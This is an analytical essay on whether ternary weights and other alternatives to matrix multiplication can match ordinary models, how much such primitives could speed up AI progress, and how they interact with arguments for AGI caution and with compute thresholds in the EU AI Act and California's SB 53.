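OpenBMB's *BitCPM-CANN-3B*, a model card from a Chinese developer of open models, compares ternary models directly with ordinary ones from the same family at four sizes. The scores are averages over 11 tests:

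| Parameters | Ordinary | Ternary | Gap | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 57.7 | 52.0 | 5.7 | 14% |
| 1 billion | 65.3 | 63.4 | 1.9 | 5% |
| 3 billion | 74.4 | 72.3 | 2.1 | 8% |
| 8 billion | 81.3 | 77.8 | 3.5 | 19% |

The gap between ternary and ordinary models shrinks sharply from the smallest size to the next, then widens again. If ternary models caught up as they grew, the gap should be smallest at 8 billion parameters. The largest ternary model gets 14.2 percent of school mathematics problems wrong, compared with 8.5 percent for the ordinary one. This is only one family, and OpenBMB may have tuned some sizes better than others. But it includes one of the largest models trained as ternary, and its results show no sign that ternary models are about to overtake ordinary ones as size increases.

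Ternary weights compare much better on the same figures if memory is the limit. The 8-billion-parameter ternary model beats the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model by more than three points. OpenBMB puts the memory saving from ternary weights at about sixfold, so the ternary model would take up less than half as much memory as the smaller ordinary one.

DeepGrove's *Maple-Preview* (2026) also suggests that ternary weights don't prevent strong reasoning. DeepGrove reports that this 20-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model solves problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad and generates 218 tokens per second on a Mac mini. DeepGrove compares Maple with other companies' models but gives no results for a version with ordinary weights trained the same way, so the ternary weights could still have made Maple considerably worse than it would otherwise be.

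### What precision does to a scaling law

The wider research on low-precision training offers some guidance on whether such gaps close. In 2024, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed a scaling law in which training with fewer bits has the same effect as using a smaller model. Kim and colleagues give it as:

```
loss  = A / N_eff^α + B / D^β + E
N_eff = N × (1 - e^(-P/γ))³
```

Here P is the number of bits, E is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to experiments. N_eff is the effective number of parameters. If γ were 2, for example, a model trained in 8 bits would be as good as one with 95 percent of its parameters, a 4-bit model as good as one with 65 percent, and a 2-bit model as good as one with 25 percent. If this is right, a developer can always make up for low precision by training a larger model, and the best number of bits doesn't depend on the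 budget.

Kumar and colleagues also give a formula for the damage caused by rounding a model after training. This damage grows with the number of training tokens and shrinks with the number of parameters. A test on a lightly trained model can therefore make rounding look safer than it would be for a small model trained on trillions of tokens.

Kim and colleagues argue that part of the loss from rounding never goes away. They illustrate this with a network that has a single weight. The weight's ideal value is 1/4, but the network must round it to a whole number, and the best choice is 0. Suppose the latent weight starts at 1/2, which rounds up to 1. The error is then large, so the next correction pushes the latent weight well below 1/2, and it rounds to 0. But 0 is slightly too low, so each of the next three corrections raises the latent weight a little, until it is back at 1/2 and rounds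 to 1 again. However long training lasts, the network spends a quarter of its time on the wrong value. Smaller corrections make each swing smaller but don't stop the cycle.

They therefore add two constants to the scaling law, one for rounding in the forward pass and one for rounding in the backward pass. Neither depends on the size of the model or the amount of data. They tested this in 375 training runs, on models with up to 910 million parameters, using 16, 8 or 4 bits. They fitted the law to the smaller models or shorter runs and then predicted the rest. Three data points would be too few for this check. Without the constant for the forward pass, the squared error of the predictions was three times as large.

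If ternary rounding leaves a constant of this kind, a ternary model could narrow the gap at first but never close it, and curves fitted to small models would wrongly predict a crossover. The experiments covered 4-bit and 8-bit formats, not ternary weights. But BitNet also rounds latent weights at a fixed threshold, so the same back-and-forth can occur.

Kim and colleagues conclude that larger training runs should use more bits. If a chip trains 1.8 times as fast in 8 bits as in 16, and 3 times as fast in 4 bits as in 16, their law implies that developers should switch from 4 to 8 bits in the forward pass above about 10²⁰ operations, and in both passes above about 5 × 10²². The second threshold is about 250 times the operations in their largest run, so it is a longer extrapolation than Zhu and colleagues' and no more certain. But 4-bit training raised the loss of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra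 by less than 0.4 percent, in a run with over 100 times as many operations as that threshold. This shows that any permanent penalty can be small when a developer keeps the sensitive layers in higher precision, though it doesn't show that 4 bits were the best choice.

In *Where, When, and How Many Bits?*, Wang and Mahoney (2026) address the question with a proof for a very simple two-layer network with one random, fixed layer and stochastic rounding. If only the forward pass is rounded, the lowest achievable error falls with compute at the same rate as in exact arithmetic. Rounding the backward pass changes the rate. This holds when the final model is an average of the weights from all training steps.

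The theorem doesn't cover BitNet, whose rounding isn't random. It is still encouraging for ternary inference, since ternary models round much more coarsely in the forward pass than in the backward pass. But it is discouraging for efforts to make training cheaper, because two thirds of the training arithmetic is in the backward pass. Kim and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a 430-million-parameter model, where 4-bit rounding raised the loss by 0.9 to 1.2 percent in the forward pass and by only 0.3 to 0.7 percent in the backward pass. The two results are compatible, because Kim and colleagues measured the penalty at a single budget, while the theorem describes how the penalty changes as budgets grow.

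### Why ternary weights save little in training

Even if quality held up completely, a ternary model would save memory when it runs but not while it trains. Bonin (2026), in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights*, adds up the memory for binary models, whose weights are all -1 or +1. During training, each weight needs 1 bit for its sign, 32 for its latent weight and 64 for two running averages that Adam, the standard training method, uses to set the size of each correction. The total is 97 bits, one more than in an ordinary 32-bit model, and a ternary weight needs 98. A binary model with 100 million weights takes up 12.5 megabytes when finished but about 1.2 gigabytes in training.

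The latent weights are still needed to train the model further after the first training run. OpenBMB's *BitCPM-CANN-8B-unquantized* is a separate version of the 8-billion-parameter model that keeps them at full precision for this purpose.

Ternary training also doesn't save time on existing chips. OpenBMB measured 148 trillion operations per second on each of its Huawei chips, compared with 155 trillion for ordinary training, because the chip still does the full matrix products and also has to round the weights. A chip designed for ternary weights could do better, but a third of the work in training dense layers would still need multipliers, so training them would be at most three times as efficient.

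The best training recipe may reduce the saving further. ParetoQ, a 2025 comparison of 1-bit to 4-bit training by Zechun Liu and colleagues, covered models from 125 million to 8 billion parameters. According to Veldanda's summary, spending about 90 percent of the training budget in full precision and switching to low-bit training only at the end gave better results than using few bits throughout. A developer who follows this recipe would save at most about 10 percent of the cost of the whole run, even if the ternary arithmetic at the end were free.

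Veldanda's experiments show that a researcher could easily miss the benefit of this recipe. With a typical learning rate for the ternary stage, the mixed model was 15 percent worse than one trained as ternary from the start, but with a rate 30 times higher, it was 5 percent better. Veldanda didn't tune the learning rate for the models trained as ternary throughout, so their disadvantage may be smaller than it looks.

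### Training without full-precision copies

Some researchers are trying to get rid of the latent weights. Bonin borrows a method from printing that reproduces grey using only black and white dots. When the method rounds a grey spot to white, it passes the error to the neighbouring spots, making them more likely to turn black.

Bonin's method carries errors over from one training step to the next. Each weight is -1 or +1 and has a small buffer that stores the part of past corrections not yet applied to it. Suppose a weight is +1 and its buffer holds -0.6, for a total of 0.4. A correction of -0.5 brings the total to -0.1. The weight then flips to -1 and the buffer becomes 0.9, which keeps the total at -0.1. With stochastic rounding, the buffer takes 2 to 8 bits, so training needs 3 to 9 bits per weight instead of 97.

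With 8-bit buffers, this worked nearly as well as latent weights. On text from Wikipedia, the loss was between 2.3 percent lower and 2.9 percent higher than with latent weights. The models had up to 19 million parameters, not counting a large full-precision word table that some of them also had. Smaller buffers did worse as the models and training runs grew. In a short test on Shakespeare's plays, 4-bit buffers were almost as good as 8-bit ones. In longer runs on Wikipedia text, their loss was 5.7 percent higher in a model with 0.5 million parameters, 14 percent higher at 3.3 million and 18 percent higher at 19 million. In the largest models, so many weights flipped at once that learning stalled, which hadn't happened in the short test. Bonin fixed this by limiting how far a buffer can move in one step.

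The method saves memory but no multiplications, because it still calculates the corrections with an ordinary backward pass. Bonin cites BOLD, a method from 2024, as an example of training without such corrections. Networks of logic gates take a lot of computation to train. No method of this kind appears to have produced a language model close to BitNet's size.

### An experiment that would settle it

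A good test would train several designs at perhaps five budgets between 10¹⁹ and 10²³ operations. Zhu and colleagues changed both the weights and the attention mechanism, so the test should include a ternary transformer and an ordinary recurrent model to separate the effects of the two changes. It should also include a transformer trained in 4 bits, the baseline a new primitive would have to beat.

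Each design would need its own search for the best learning rate and shape at the smaller budgets, and repeated runs to measure the noise. The researchers would then fit their curves and publish a prediction for 10²³ before training the largest models. If the ternary curve were steeper, it would show in the result at 10²³, and nobody could attribute the steeper slope to a badly tuned small model.

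Models should be compared at equal cost, not at equal numbers of parameters or operations, because a model with a somewhat higher loss can still be the better choice if it is cheap enough to make larger. By Kaplan and colleagues' estimate of how loss falls with size, a model whose loss is 1 percent higher needs about 14 percent more parameters to make up the difference, and one whose loss is 5 percent higher needs nearly twice as many. A ternary model with a 5 percent penalty would therefore have to cost about half as much per parameter to train to match a conventional model at equal cost. Today it costs slightly more per parameter. Researchers could measure the penalty now, but they would have to estimate the cost of training on a chip that doesn't exist yet.

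This wouldn't be very expensive. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit rate needs about 70,000 hours for 10²³ operations. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that is about $175,000 for each of the largest models, or roughly 1/380 of what Llama 3 405B's training run would cost by the same estimate. A leading lab could easily afford the whole experiment and may already have run it privately. The lack of a published result is weak evidence against a crossover, because a lab that found one would have a reason to keep it secret. However, the lab would also have a reason to start ordering different chips, which outsiders might notice.

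## What a cheaper primitive would do to the pace of AI progress

If a new primitive did well in such an experiment, developers could reach a given level of AI capability sooner. How much sooner depends on the size of the saving and on how fast they are already adding computing power by other means.

### Turning a saving into months

Researchers measure a better training method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function f(C) of the old method's compute C, so the new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C).

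A cheaper primitive lowers the cost of each operation rather than the number of operations. Its gain is the factor by which it cuts costs, divided by the factor by which compute must grow to make up for any loss of quality. For example, if a primitive made training three times cheaper but raised the model's loss by 5 percent, the model would need about 1.9 times as many parameters to compensate, and the gain would be 3/1.9, or about 1.6.

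To turn a gain into time, we can ask how long developers would otherwise have to wait for their compute to grow by the same factor:

```
months gained = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(yearly growth in training compute)
```

Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for notable AI models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 5-fold a year for leading language models since 2020, and Epoch AI puts the 90 percent interval at 4 to 6. The table shows the months gained at these and two other rates:

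| Gain | 2.5-fold a year | 4.1-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 15-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 1.8 | 7.7 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 30.2 | 19.6 | 17.2 | 10.2 |

At 4.1-fold annual growth, a twofold gain is worth about 6 months and a tenfold gain about 20. At Epoch AI's latest rate, they are worth about 5 and 17 months. If arithmetic becomes ten times cheaper, the formula for partial savings gives a gain of 1.2 when arithmetic makes up a fifth of the total cost and 1.8 when it makes up half. In these cases, even a very good replacement for the multiplier would bring AI progress forward by only one to four months.

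A saving would matter more if compute grew more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI expects total chip production to limit them more directly once their share is much larger. Training runs have also lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, a limit that the leading labs would reach around 2027.

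The 15-fold column allows for progress in software, meaning better algorithms and data, which also reduces the compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists estimates of this progress from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, all very uncertain. Even at 3-fold, software and compute together improve 15-fold a year, and a tenfold gain brings AI forward by 10 months instead of 17. At 10-fold, the post's own guess, the gain would bring AI forward by 7 months.

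### When only inference gets cheaper

Most alternatives to matrix multiplication, including ternary weights and Tensordyne's Napier, make inference cheaper and leave the cost of training almost unchanged. Cheaper inference can still speed up AI progress, because developers now use a lot of inference to build the next model.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case. The model uses inference to generate many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months the company's progress came from reinforcement learning and other work after the initial training.

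Suppose that inference makes up 60 percent of the cost of developing a model and becomes ten times cheaper. Development then becomes about 2.2 times cheaper overall, which is equivalent to about 6 months of growth at 5-fold per year. The 60 percent is an invented figure, and the true share probably varies a lot between labs.

Cheaper inference would also change which models are worth training. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022, the most efficient way to use a growing training budget is to increase parameters and training text in equal proportion. Leading labs instead train smaller models on more text. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, describes frontier models as overtrained by up to 100 times relative to Chinchilla. The labs accept less efficient training because smaller models cost less to run, for customers and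 during reinforcement learning. If inference got cheaper, they could move back towards larger models and get more capability from the same training budget.

Models also produce training data for other models. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities while using 3 percent of its training compute. Such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train the large model. Running the large model to produce the data also costs money, and a primitive that helped only inference would reduce that cost.

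AI research uses more and more inference. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. If inference were ten times cheaper, the same money would pay for ten times as many AI agents. But agents that do AI research also need chips to train and test models. If training cost as much as before, they couldn't run many more experiments, and a lab that already had more ideas than it could test would gain little.

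Inference capacity is growing quickly without a new primitive. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The first figure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, where sceptics of new arithmetic expect the largest gains. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of inference would add as much capacity as about five and a half months of growth.

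### One-off gains and steeper curves

So far the gain has been a fixed factor, the same at every compute budget. A method can also make the scaling curve steeper, so that its advantage grows with compute. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls as 1/C^0.09 for an old method, where C is training compute, and as 1/C^0.10 for a new one. The first exponent is close to what Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers. Suppose also that the two methods do equally well at some starting budget. To match the old method at 1,000 times that budget, the new method needs only 1,000^0.9, or about 500, times the budget, which is a gain of about 2.

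| Compute used by the old method | Gain, fixed discount | Gain, exponent 0.10 | Gain, exponent 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times as much | 2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times | 2 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 million times | 2 | 4.0 | 32 |

If compute grows 5-fold a year, it increases 1,000-fold in a little over four years. The method with an exponent of 0.10 would therefore look useless at first, match the fixed saving after about four years and then exceed it.

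The history of language models suggests that steepening the scaling curve has mattered far more than cutting compute by a constant factor. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed or swapped single improvements in a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

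These experiments explained less than a 10-fold gain. Most of the changes gave less than a 2-fold gain each, and their benefits overlapped. The separate gains multiply to a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that was standard before transformers, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Published estimates put the additional gain from mixture-of-experts designs, better data and other changes that the team didn't test at less than another factor of 10.

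The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. The team extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which it takes as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023. At that budget, switching from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain. Moving from Kaplan and colleagues' balance of parameters and data to Chinchilla's gives another factor of 3.7, and all other changes together give a factor of 2.6.

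The total is a factor of about 3,360. Measured in logarithms, so that the factors add, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of it. The team thinks better data, or many small innovations it didn't study, could explain why Ho and colleagues' figure is 6.5 times larger.

This result depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the curves have to extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Zhu and colleagues' projected crossover for the MatMul-free model requires extrapolating by less than two orders of magnitude. But the experiments already showed the central finding, that transformers improve faster than LSTMs, without extrapolation.

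On the available evidence, a cheaper primitive would most likely bring a one-off gain. In Kumar and colleagues' scaling law, using fewer bits acts like removing a fixed share of the parameters, which doesn't change the slope of the scaling curve. If Kim and colleagues are right that part of the loss from rounding never goes away, the advantage of low-precision arithmetic would shrink as models grew.

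Zhu and colleagues' projection is the main evidence for a steeper curve. But their model replaces attention with a recurrent unit, and in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments the recurrent network had the flatter curve. That comparison used an old type of LSTM, so newer recurrent designs might do better.

Small experiments could also miss a primitive that improves faster with scale. Gundlach and colleagues note that some algorithms may do worse than existing ones at small scales and better at large ones. A researcher without a large budget would probably discard such a primitive.

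Even a twofold efficiency gain would be a major result by the standards of model design. The Dwarkesh Podcast piece reports an experiment that combined model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, and better data gave a 12.0-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, a twofold gain is about half of the gain from recipes. According to the piece, this kind of measurement undervalues model design because many of the most important changes made it possible to use more compute, for example by keeping large training runs stable.

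### The ceiling on cheaper arithmetic

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a general reason to expect a one-off gain. It groups quantization with other improvements that fit a model to particular hardware, such as better GPU code. This work continues as hardware changes, but the gains on any given set-up are limited, because a chip can't be busy more than 100 percent of the time and a weight can't take less than one bit. Byrnes guesses that such work might make a hasty first version 20 times as efficient, and a version that engineers have already spent months improving perhaps 3 times as efficient.

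Rounding numbers to fewer bits can bring only a limited further gain. If all resource use fell in proportion to the number of bits, switching from NVIDIA's 4-bit format (4.5 bits per number) to ternary weights (1.75) would be a 2.6-fold gain, equal to 7 months of growth at 5-fold a year. Going to one bit would equal 11 months, and further rounding would then gain nothing. The real gains would be smaller because most resource use doesn't fall that much; the KV cache is one example.

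The one-bit limit on quantization matters less for primitives that change what a layer computes. Belcak and Wattenhofer's tree skips 99.7 percent of a layer's neurons, and a network of logic gates has no weights to round. These designs could in principle far exceed the gains possible from quantization, but they have the weakest evidence of working in large language models.

Byrnes also warns against counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys chips that support a smaller number format, and its engineers then find a way to train in that format without losing quality. The gain might appear in hardware statistics and again in the company's account of its algorithms. Forecasters could make the same mistake with a new primitive by adding its gain to a hardware trend that already depends on such changes. Smaller number formats have driven much of the speedup of NVIDIA's chips, but they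 will stop helping when they can't get any smaller, so a new primitive might only keep the old trend going.

Byrnes checks this view against nanochat, a small training project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less seven years later. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, fitting the software to the hardware for 2.5, and better data for 8. This breakdown is a guess, and others would also fit the total, but it shows that rapid progress doesn't require any single large improvement.

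An online assessment from 2024, written soon after the MatMul-free paper appeared, was more favorable. Its author called the result "a pretty big deal" and thought that a leading lab without a clearly better method should look into it. The author also thought the saving would matter most if a shortage of training data or limits on power use stopped developers from simply scaling up. This agrees with the higher values in the 2.5-fold column above.

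But the author also expected adoption to be slow, because hardware, software and engineers' skills all favour matrix multiplication. He or she put the chance of industrial use within a few years at about 15 percent. Two and a half years later, no company is known to use the complete design at scale, though ternary weights on their own are used on laptops and phones.

### The possibility of a sudden jump

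Byrnes doesn't expect AI progress to stay gradual. The ceiling applies to doing the same thing more efficiently, and Byrnes thinks a different kind of learning algorithm will eventually replace language models. It would learn with little training data and very little compute, perhaps as little as a single gaming graphics card provides. The main argument is that the human brain learns to do science and run companies using an algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. Once someone found a comparable algorithm, the world's existing chips would provide far more compute than it needed, and AI could improve very suddenly.

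By the formula for months, a 1,000-fold gain would equal more than four years of 5-fold annual growth. But the formula is of little use here because it assumes that old and new methods reach the same capabilities with different amounts of compute. Byrnes believes that language models will never reach some of these capabilities, however much compute they use.

Critics usually reply that people rarely overlook very profitable breakthroughs for long. With so many well-funded researchers looking for better algorithms, someone should find a weak early version first, and others should improve it step by step. Byrnes concedes that exceptions are rare but mentions a few, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. Critics add that several newer alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba, have roughly matched it without clearly beating it. This could mean that all good methods run into the same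 limits, or only that these methods are too similar.

None of the primitives proposed so far is the kind of learning algorithm Byrnes has in mind. Ternary models, trees and gate networks all learn as ordinary networks do, by making many small corrections to reduce an error. Evidence for a sudden jump therefore doesn't support the claim that replacing matrix multiplication would cause one.

Hardware is the main connection between the two ideas. A new algorithm that needed special chips would spread only as fast as factories could make them, but one that ran tolerably well on GPUs could spread immediately. The largest known data centre already has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If the algorithm needed as little compute as Byrnes expects, that data centre would have more than enough, even if the algorithm ran a thousand times less efficiently on GPUs than on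 ideal hardware.

### The trends a new primitive would add to

A gain that is small compared with the growth of training compute can be very large compared with the progress of chips. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips rises by about 40 percent a year. At that rate, it doubles in about two years and improves tenfold in almost seven. Performance per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023, so a tenfold improvement would equal almost six years of progress at that rate.

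Training compute grows much faster than chips improve because companies keep spending more. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training the leading models rises 3.5-fold a year. As long as that continues, halving the cost of computation gives a company the same benefit as waiting about five months. If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips improved, and the same saving would be equivalent to waiting 1.7 years. A cheaper primitive would therefore matter most if investors stopped funding larger budgets or electricity supply limited the growth of compute.

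A gain that required new chips would also arrive gradually. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and few old chips go out of use, the chips sold in the latest year make up 60 percent of all computing power. Even if every new chip used a primitive twice as efficient, total capacity after a year would be only 1.6 times what it would have been with ordinary chips. By contrast, a method that ran on existing GPUs could reach almost all of them within weeks.

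AI capabilities are improving faster than any of these hardware trends. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original measurements showed time horizons doubling every four months. An update in November 2026 found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. If the four-month doubling continued for the three years that a new chip can take to develop, time horizons would double nine times, growing about 500-fold, before the chip went on sale.

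Some of this speed comes from AI itself. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR's best guess is that about 80 percent of the speed-up comes from using AI in research. The true speed-up could be from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR was nevertheless confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

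If overall progress were twice as fast, every number of months in the first table would halve. A tenfold gain would still cut the cost of training the same models to a tenth, but competitors without it would catch up in half the time.

### AI systems as inventors of primitives

AI could also change how long it takes to find a new primitive and put it to use. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Each attempt at one of the eight machine learning problems could use up to 40 hours on a single H100. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models on this test has doubled about every three months.

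Much of the research on new primitives looks suitable for this kind of AI. Finding a good learning rate for a ternary model, or a better starting point for a network of gates, takes many small experiments whose results are easy to check. Flaws in gate networks went unfixed for three years, and AI systems looking for them might have fixed them within weeks.

Finding a primitive that makes large models better is harder. In TasteVal, the models' final results relative to the expert's doubled only every 14.6 months from 2023 onward, with no acceleration. The recent progress has mainly been in reaching a given result with less compute. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback, whereas the value of a new primitive may become clear only after a long training run. METR has found models weaker at work that is hard to check. For example, Newsroom America reports that METR asked models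 to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

The size of the experiments matters too. Forty hours on an H100 at 40 percent of its peak rate comes to about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, a little more than Zhu and colleagues used to train their smallest model. An AI researcher with that much compute could compare hundreds of tiny designs, but it couldn't tell which would have a steeper curve at 10²³ operations. Epoch AI similarly argues that if most software progress has come from scaling up a few innovations, AI researchers can't speed it up much without more training compute. A primitive that made training cheaper would ease this limit, so it could be worth more to a lab with capable AI researchers than the formula for months suggests.

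AI could speed up writing the software that new primitives lack. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster with an AI model's help. Those who used the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. Belcak and Wattenhofer's tree would need similar optimization on GPUs. But OpenAI reports that its agents complete only 25 percent of tasks that involve writing code for inference and serving systems, compared with 46 percent of all research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

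The progress of AI researchers could also affect the timing of advanced AI more than any likely primitive. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive calculation, and it assumes that the trend continues and applies to research at leading labs. The shift of about 19 months is slightly more than a tenfold gain in training would save at 5-fold annual growth. It also doesn't depend on a new chip, while a new primitive probably would. AI can speed up the design of a chip much more easily than its manufacture, which takes months.

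## What it would mean for the case for caution

Some people think it is too early to worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. They believe that language models can't become AGI and that the new paradigm it requires is far off. A replacement for matrix multiplication could be part of such a paradigm. It could also weaken rules that governments have written, or might want to write, to slow AI down.

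### The argument from a missing paradigm

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and asks how long we should expect to wait for one. Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given number of years will probably last about as long again. If the last advance came a years ago, the usual formula is:

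```
chance of a comparable advance within t years = t / (a + t)
```

Transformers are nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/12, or 25 percent. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, so the same calculation gives roughly 25 percent within five years. Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI requires another advance of this size should expect a 25 percent chance of one in the next three to five years.

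Alexander does the calculation only for deep learning and the transformer, but the post lists six landmarks, and the formula works for any of them:

| Latest advance of comparable size | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 1950s | about 70 | 23 years | 70 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
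| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 1.3 years | 4 years |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |

The answer depends almost entirely on which row you pick, and sceptics disagree about which to pick. According to Alexander, Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, while Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Someone who thinks the field went wrong as early as 1967 could use the same law to justify a wait of decades.

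Each row also rests on a single interval. The landmarks were chosen in hindsight as the steps that led to today's chatbots, so the recent ones are bound to look closer together. The next big advance might not be the one AGI needs. Alexander expects progress to be faster than the law predicts, because there are now far more researchers and AI will soon be helping them. Similarly, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could help bring about fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

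I wouldn't put much weight on the 25 percent figure, then, but the reply doesn't depend on it. The sceptics' conclusion holds only if we can be confident that the wait will be long, and six dates can't justify that confidence. Even a 10 percent chance that the wait ends within five years would be a reason to prepare.

None of the six advances changed the primitive. Neural networks have computed weighted sums since the 1950s, so a new paradigm could easily keep matrix multiplication. The primitive could also change within the current paradigm. If we apply Lindy's law to the weighted sum, the chance of a replacement reaches 25 percent only after about 23 years.

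The primitive matters more for the second half of Alexander's reply, which is that a new paradigm could be scaled up quickly. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but developers spent most of that time building larger models, and the computing power for large models now exists. If language models stopped improving, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while the labs try ideas they already have, after which scaling would resume where it had stopped.

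That is plausible for a method that runs on GPUs. If the method needed a different primitive, most existing chips would be of little use, and developers would have to wait for new ones, which take two to three years to develop. According to Hooker, neural networks went decades without suitable hardware. So the sceptics could be right about a long delay in this one case, though outsiders would probably get some warning from chip orders.

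### How laws count a training run

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why governments can regulate computing power more easily than data or algorithms. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Governments can deny people access to chips, a few companies dominate key steps in making them, and the amount of computation is easy to measure. Measuring computation depends on agreeing what to count.

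The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Article 3 defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, instead counts "integer or floating-point operations" and sets its threshold at 10²⁶. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) counts operations of every type, because floating-point arithmetic might not remain the standard for training.

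For ordinary models the two wordings give the same total. Suppose a training run takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in dense layers, and ignore everything else:

| How the developer trains the model | Floating-point operations | Integer or floating-point operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer on GPUs | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Ternary model on GPUs | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Ternary model, forward pass on integer adders | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
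| All products in integer arithmetic | close to 0 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

On a GPU, the usual training software stores the rounded weights as floating-point numbers, so using a ternary model doesn't reduce the count of floating-point operations. A chip that added 8-bit integers in the forward pass would cut the European count by a third, and this run would fall below the threshold. The backward pass would still count if the error signals were floating-point numbers, even if the chip only added or subtracted them.

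Other primitives are harder to classify. The Act describes floating-point numbers as having a whole-number exponent, so a logarithmic number, whose exponent has a fractional part, doesn't seem to be one. L-Mul would count because its inputs are ordinary floating-point numbers, even though the chip combines them with an integer adder. Training a logic-gate network takes floating-point arithmetic and would count under both laws. If someone learned to train gates directly on bits, the total could be zero in Europe. In California, it could depend on whether an AND of two bits is an integer operation, which is arguable.

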